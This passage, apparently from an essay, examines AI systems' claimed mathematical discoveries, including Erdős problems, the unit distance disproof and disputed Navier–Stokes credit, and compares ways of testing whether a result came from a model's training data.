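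Problem 935 is the only one of the four "independent rediscoveries" with good evidence that Aletheia's solution was independent of the known earlier one. The log shows that Aletheia did not visit the page with van Doorn's comment, and van Doorn wrote the comment after the model's training cutoff. Both facts are necessary, because a log can rule out looking something up but not remembering it. The earlier solutions to the other three problems date from 1981, 2012 and 2014, so the training data could have included any of them.

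The four new results may also have been known already. They count as new because nobody has found an earlier solution, and problem 935 also counted as new until van Doorn read the paper.

### The register of AI work on Erdős problems

In late 2025 hobbyists joined in. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little headway when told a problem was unsolved, so they presented the problems as easier than they were. The model could evidently work on an open problem while its instructions understated the difficulty.

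On Christmas morning Barreto posted a solution to Erdős problem 333, which looked like the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős and Donald Newman had published the answer in 1977, before Erdős asked the question. Barreto admitted the mistake, which was the second of its kind, and urged everyone to search the literature more thoroughly. By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had a solution to problem 728 for which nobody could find a precedent. Liu describes the problem as minor and within reach of known methods.

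The mathematician Terence Tao started a public register to keep track of such claims. It is no longer updated, but Jiang and colleagues counted its entries, which run to 30 June 2026:

| Category | Problems | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | Little human involvement; no comparable published work found |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | Little human involvement; comparable work found afterwards |
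| AI building on literature | 37 | Little human involvement; comparable work known beforehand |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | Significant human involvement |
| Literature search | 77 | AI helped to look for earlier work |
| Formalisation | 184 | AI helped to write a result in a form that a proof checker can test |
| Rewriting | 9 | AI helped with the exposition |
| Computation | 3 | AI helped with calculations |

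In the top two rows, the AI system worked largely alone and nobody knew of comparable work at the time. If no problem appears in both rows, they contain 81 problems, and people later found a precedent for 24 of them, or about 30%. That share can rise, because a problem moves from the top row to the second whenever someone finds an older paper that anticipated the result.

The register's figure of 24 out of 81 can't be generalized to all AI mathematics, because the register includes partial, incorrect and unverified results, its contributors chose what to list, and "comparable" work need not be identical. The drop from ten out of ten in Weil's post to nine out of 13 at DeepMind and 24 out of 81 in the register is also weak evidence of progress. GPT-5 had been looking for old solutions in the first case, Aletheia was mostly trying to produce its own in the second, and the register includes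 claims that nobody has checked against the literature as thoroughly as Feng and colleagues checked theirs.

There is no such accounting for most other recent claims. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) surveyed 32,944 mathematics preprints from March to August 2026. Among papers in which AI made a substantive contribution, it found 717 entries for named open problems and labelled 510 of them fully resolved. The labels rely on the authors' own descriptions, so the survey would also miss any earlier solutions those authors missed. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, based on about 4,000 attempted problems. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) says the backlash against AI-generated proofs arose partly because they fail to acknowledge earlier work. It recommends that mathematicians work through such proofs before building on them, partly to separate the new ideas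 from the old.

### Results that were plainly new

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced a result that needed no such search. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Equally spaced points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and well-chosen grids give somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that for any positive ε, however small, the number never exceeds n^(1+ε) when n is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved this with a construction from algebraic number theory, a branch of mathematics distant from geometry. The Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem* reports that Will Sawin soon improved the construction to an exponent above 1.014. Ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 1.014 gives about 25 times as many pairs as points when n is 10¹⁰⁰.

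Nobody doubted the answer was new, because so many people had looked for one. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a companion paper by nine mathematicians, Bloom recalls that the problem was one of Erdős's favourites and that Erdős returned to it many times. Bloom had put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems a month before the announcement.

A rough calculation shows why a problem's fame matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a problem has a forgotten solution, and that each expert who works on the problem has a 30% chance of coming across the solution if it exists. If one expert finds nothing, the chance that a forgotten solution exists falls only to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.5), or about 41%. If twenty experts find nothing, it falls below 0.1%. Real experts share blind spots, so the chance falls more slowly in practice, but a famous problem attracts far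 more than twenty experts.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, is an even clearer case. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found with Claude, consisting of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note. The proof checker established that the theorem is true. Understanding AI reported the result that month under the headline *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. It was common knowledge that no one had proved the hypothesis before, and any model trained on mathematical text will have seen many statements that it was unsolved. Human teaching had therefore already supplied what a model needed to recognise the proof as a discovery.

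A problem's fame shows that its solution is new, but the ideas behind the solution may not be. The MAA article argues that the unit distance model used approaches mathematicians had already explored, and that its advantage was that it assumed Erdős was wrong and kept applying known methods until one worked. The companion paper supports part of this, since one step requires knowing enough number theory to see that existing theory answers the question once it is phrased correctly. But no one had successfully applied those tools to this problem, and most human discoveries also apply known tools in unexpected places. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation.

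Days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. If the model did find it independently, the construction may well have been new to Claude, but the answer was already known.

### Correct, but whose idea?

A literature search cannot find unpublished work. Liu notes that when OpenAI released ten results from its Astra model in August 2026, researchers in the field suggested that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. A sharper dispute followed in September.

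The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, and its official wording allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time under such a force. About 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours and exchanged about 2.7 million messages. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

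The origin of the method is still disputed. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

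Checking the proof in Lean can't show which account is correct, because the proof is valid under both. The dates don't settle the question either. Buckmaster and Alpöge announced related results at about the same time, but Jiang and colleagues point out that these concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Outsiders can read OpenAI's manuscript and rerun the proof checker, but they can't rerun the search, because the model is internal. To determine which account is correct, they would need to know what OpenAI's staff had heard, what text the model had trained on, and when the method first appeared in the agents' messages.

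The answer affects what the system can be credited with finding. If Buckmaster and Alpöge already had the method, it was not new to the record, even though no library contained it. OpenAI's agents could still have rediscovered it independently, in which case it was new to the model. If word of the method reached OpenAI and shaped the search, the agents contributed the proof but not the idea behind it. The Clay Institute responded on 11 September that the problem was "apparently" settled and that it would take its time evaluating the proof and assigning credit.

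## What test could show that a result did not come from the training data?

After a company announces a proof, outsiders can rarely work out where the ideas in the proof came from. Researchers therefore try to design tests in advance so that the answers can't have been in the system's training data.

### Contamination comes in degrees

Contamination usually means that the training data contained a test's answer. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that Terence Tao treated it as a matter of degree in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. At one end, the literature already contains the solution and the model reproduces it. Towards the other end, the model applies or recombines known techniques, which can amount to legitimate research.

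No test can show that the training data contributed nothing to a result. A model could prove Varignon's theorem by reproducing a textbook proof, by translating that proof into vectors, or by finding the step of drawing a diagonal after learning only the midsegment theorem for triangles. The training data contributed something in all three cases, though a good test can rule out the first and perhaps the second.

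It can be hard to tell whether a real result came from the training data. In January 2026, Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 281. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that earlier proofs may have influenced the answer, but that Tao found the model's proof "rather different". The same article mentions a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, of which only 1% to 2% succeeded. Announced successes leave out the failures, so a proper test has to choose its problems beforehand.

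### Questions with unpublished answers

First Proof, a project that began in February 2026, takes questions from mathematicians' own research. The contributors had already solved them with short proofs that they had never published or posted online, which rules out copying those proofs from the literature. Because every question has a known answer, a failure is more informative than it would be on an open problem.

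In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten questions, and thirty experts refereed the 39 submissions without knowing who had written them. Seven of the ten questions had at least one submission that passed. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best model scored six or seven, so the other three systems together passed at most one question that the best model did not.

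An unpublished proof may still contain published mathematics, which weakens the test. Someone else may have published the same result in a paper the contributor never saw, as happened repeatedly in DeepMind's study of 700 Erdős problems. A short proof is also likely to rely on standard tools. Each question can be used only once, because later models can train on the published solution. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection of mathematical statements in Lean, already includes some of First Proof's problems.

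### Problems that are still open

If nobody has solved a problem, a model has no solution to copy. FrontierMath Erdős, which Thomas Bloom built with Tom Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI, tests models on 68 conjectures. Bloom chose them in August 2026 from the 652 problems then open on his Erdős website, picking ones whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

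In the results from September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra settled three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

One of the five was Erdős's problem 1, which dates from 1931. The problem is to find how small the largest number can be in a set of n whole numbers if no two different selections from the set have the same sum. For n = 4, the powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known construction had reached about 0.22 × 2ⁿ, and Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily small. The answer was new, although the proof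 builds it with linear algebra, a standard tool.

Comparing repeated attempts at the same problem can also help test for recall. Astra disproved problem 74 six times, using three distinct arguments, and proved problem 126 four times, also using three. A memorised proof would probably come out much the same each time, so the variety is mild evidence against recall. However, similar proofs do not show recall, since Astra's two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same even though nobody had published one for it to memorise.

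This design still can't measure how new the ideas are. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change in existing methods that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to tell whether this has happened. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model that scores zero may only be able to recite its training data, or the problems may have been too hard for it, or it may have failed to write a correct argument in Lean.

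A success can also come from a mistake in the formal statement, because a model can prove or disprove a faulty statement without solving the intended problem. *Formal Conjectures* supplied 50 of the 68 statements, and its contributors have corrected 291 statements across the whole collection that did not match the intended mathematics.

An open problem also stops working as a test once its solution could be in a model's training data. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's mass release of proofs that month. The models that Epoch AI had tested by then all had training cutoffs in June or earlier, before any of these problems were solved. Testers will have to remove the solved problems when they test models with later cutoffs.

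Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, avoid Lean by choosing problems whose answers a program can check, such as an arrangement of points that beats the published record. Most of their 113 problems are unsolved. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three new results. Wang and colleagues argue that unknown solutions can't be in any training data. This claim is slightly too strong, because a problem listed as unsolved may have a forgotten solution, as several on Bloom's website did.

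### Results newer than the training data

One test is to give a model problems that were solved after its training ended, since the answers are known but the model should not have seen them. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collected 110 problems that mathematicians or AI systems solved in 2026 and tested seven models on 40 of them.

Publication dates alone can't show that a solution was absent from a model's training data. For 55 of the 110 problems, the published solution credits an AI system with the key mathematics, and a company's newest model may have learned from its earlier system's work before anyone outside the company saw it. Yao and colleagues therefore also give each model a "clean" score, which leaves out problems that the developer's own systems solved and problems whose solutions appeared by the model's cutoff.

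Each attempt lasted up to three hours, and the testing program told models that stopped early to continue:

| Model | Solved without any search, of 40 | Clean score without search | Solved with live web access, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 7 | 4 of 15 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 of 30 | 24 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 3 of 33 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 1 of 5 | 15 |
| GPT-6-luna | 2 | 2 of 15 | 16 |
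| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 of 19 | 2 |

The last column mostly measures skill at looking things up. Counting runs in which models could stop when they liked, models with web access succeeded 181 times, and in 167 of those runs the model had fetched a page containing a solution. For example, no model solved Erdős problem 152 in 28 attempts without live web access, but 11 of 14 attempts with access succeeded, each after the model opened the problem's web page or discussion thread.

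The successes without search are few, and most are modest. Yao and colleagues also ran a version in which models could search only material from before the solutions appeared. Of the 53 successes across both conditions, 44 came from three problems that people had solved with short constructions. GPT-6.1-sol solved a larger share of the clean problems than of all 40, so the clean scores give no sign that leaked solutions explain the successes. This is weak evidence, though, because it rests on four successes in 15. Persistence also mattered, since GPT-6.1-sol solved only two problems when it could stop early.

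Rediscovery tests depend on knowing when a model's training data end. As Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) note in *A Language Model from 1913*, a model's reported cutoff can differ from its effective one. Even if a solution appeared after the cutoff, mathematicians may have discussed its decisive idea earlier in talks or partial results.

### Models trained only on old text

Moving the training cutoff back a century puts many famous discoveries after it. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens ending in 1913.

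Levine and colleagues call such models free of contamination "by construction", but they also report that talkie knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues measured these leaks by asking five models about historical events. The table gives the share of events about which each model supplied correct information beyond what was in the question:

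| Model | Parameters | Text ends | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

A low figure in the last column is reassuring only if the model shows substantial knowledge from before its cutoff. TimeCapsuleLLM showed no knowledge of later events, but it showed almost none of earlier events either.

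Leaks are hard to stop. Information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 leaked into TypewriterLM. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to periodicals that a library had catalogued under the year the series began. Levine and colleagues found that modern text-recognition software can insert modern facts when it transcribes an old page. Teaching a model to hold a conversation can also cause leaks, because developers often use a modern model for this. For instance, Claude graded talkie's answers during training. Luo and colleagues restricted the answers in TypewriterLM's conversational training to words from the historical source passage, plus a short list of common function words.

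Neither project has reported a test of discovery. Levine and colleagues propose checking whether a model like talkie could arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. In their closest experiment, they gave models trained on text from before 1931 a few examples of Python code and 100 tries at each new programming problem. The models solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Programming was new to the model, but the examples in the prompt contained most of what it needed.

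### What a library from 1910 contains about general relativity

Demis Hassabis has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The theory explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. If the text stopped at the end of 1910, it could still include these clues:

| Published | Language | Clue |
|---|---|---|
| 1873 | English | William Clifford's translation of Bernhard Riemann's lecture on curved spaces |
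| 1876 | English | Clifford's suggestion that matter and its motion are really changes in the curvature of space |
| 1882 | English | Simon Newcomb's finding that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts |
| 1890 | German | Loránd Eötvös's measurements showing that gravity accelerates different materials equally |
| 1898 | German | Paul Gerber's formula for the motion of Mercury's orbit |
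| 1900 | French | Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita's calculus for curved spaces, which Einstein later used |
| 1905 | German | Einstein's special theory of relativity |
| 1907 | German | Einstein's argument that gravity is locally equivalent to acceleration, and so must bend light |
| 1909 | German | Hermann Minkowski's treatment of space and time as a single four-dimensional geometry |

A model would still have to see that these belong together and find the equations that connect matter to curvature. The obvious check is whether its theory accounts for Mercury. In general relativity, the orbit turns by this angle on each circuit:

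6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the orbit's average radius (strictly, half its longest diameter) and e a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this gives about 0.1035 arcseconds, which adds up to 43 over the 415 circuits in a century.

That check would not be enough, because Gerber had published an equivalent formula in 1898, with a derivation that physicists later rejected. A model could copy the right formula from his paper. A better check is a prediction that had not yet been published. General relativity implies that starlight grazing the Sun bends by about 1.75 arcseconds, roughly twice the value Einstein published in 1911. If a model trained only on text up to 1910 derived the full value, the result would be hard to explain as recall.

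The table makes the task look easier than it was because I already knew the answer when I chose its rows. The same library contained other explanations for Mercury, including an unseen planet, dust near the Sun, and a proposal to change the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to 2.00000016. The examiner's question could also reveal the answer. An examiner who asked how curved space might explain Mercury's orbit would already have made much of the selection that Einstein had to make.

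A failure would be just as hard to interpret. Six of the nine clues first appeared in German or French, while talkie and TypewriterLM were trained mainly or entirely on English. Either model might fail because its training data lacked the clues, or because it is too small to use them.

### Removing a result and asking for it again

Researchers can try to remove a result from a finished model instead of training a model without it. This is called *unlearning*, and it involves adjusting the model's parameters to make it forget the result. Yang (2025) proposed this as a test of discovery in *Unlearning as Ablation* but did not carry it out.

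One of Yang's examples is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which finds a string in a text without going back over letters it has already read. Suppose it is looking for "ababc" in "abababc". The first four letters match and the fifth does not. The last two matching letters, "ab", are also the start of the string, so the algorithm keeps them and continues from the fifth letter. The test would have four steps:

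1. List everything that gives the algorithm away, including its name, code, paraphrases and the intermediate results that lead to it. Yang calls this the *forget-closure*.
2. Make the model unlearn the whole list.
3. Check for leftovers by rephrasing questions, examining the model's internal state, and seeing whether a little retraining brings the knowledge back.
4. Ask the model for an efficient method, and run its program on hidden test cases.

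It is hard to decide how much related material to remove from the training data along with the result. If an examiner testing a model on Varignon's theorem removed only the theorem, the model could still prove it by drawing one diagonal and applying the midpoint theorem for triangles. Removing the midpoint theorem as well would make the task harder. But the axioms of geometry also imply Varignon's theorem, so the examiner has to stop somewhere, and that choice determines how impressive a success would be.

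In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used unlearning to suppress models' direct recall of well-known algorithms, then asked the models to work them out from their remaining knowledge. The algorithms that models recovered tended to have a simple structure or central idea. In a separate test without unlearning, preventing a model from writing an algorithm's name reduced the recovery rate by 19–39%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models rely too heavily on memory. That is plausible, although banning words may also disrupt sound reasoning.

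They treat the recovery rate after unlearning as a rough upper limit on a model's ability to innovate. This makes sense if the main problem is leftover knowledge, which can only raise the rate. But unlearning can also damage a model's reasoning, which would make the rate too low. Zhao and colleagues encountered such damage, which they call "thought collapse", and added a verifier that helped prevent it. The rate is an upper limit only if little damage remained.

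### Asking the system which results are new

In all these tests, people know or decide what counts as new. The mathematician keeps a proof private, Bloom picks the open problems, and the engineers choose the cutoff date or the knowledge to remove. The system answers the problem it is given, and it could get a perfect score without being able to tell whether its answer is new. First Proof comes closest to testing whether a system can recognize novelty, because its referees also judged whether submissions cited earlier work accurately.

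A direct test could use results that the system has produced, only some of which were in its training data. Before being allowed to search, the system would estimate the probability that each result is new to it. Examiners would then score these estimates by AUROC, as researchers do for novelty detectors. They should ask for the estimates in a fresh session, because a system may reproduce a known proof without mentioning its source, as GPT-5 did with one by Noga Alon.

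The system could do well on such a test by using clues in the statements. It might recognise the name of a famous open problem, or label anything difficult as new. One control is to give only the statements to another model with different training data. If that model sorts them equally well, the first system may have succeeded without drawing on any record of what it learned.

A stronger control compares two versions of the same model, one trained with certain theorems and one without. Suppose there are 200 theorems, and the version that never saw them calls 150 of them new, for an apparent accuracy of 75%. If the version that did see them also calls 140 of them new, seeing them made little difference to the count, and most of the apparent success comes from how the theorems look. Unlearning the theorems would take less compute than training a second model, but the system might then react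 to damage from the unlearning instead of to the missing knowledge.

After recording these answers, the examiners could let the system search the literature and revise them. The original answers concern what is new to the model, while the revised ones concern what is new to the published literature. To score the revised answers fairly, the examiners need to include some results that they know were published earlier but that a quick search would miss, such as the 1961 solution to Erdős problem 1043.
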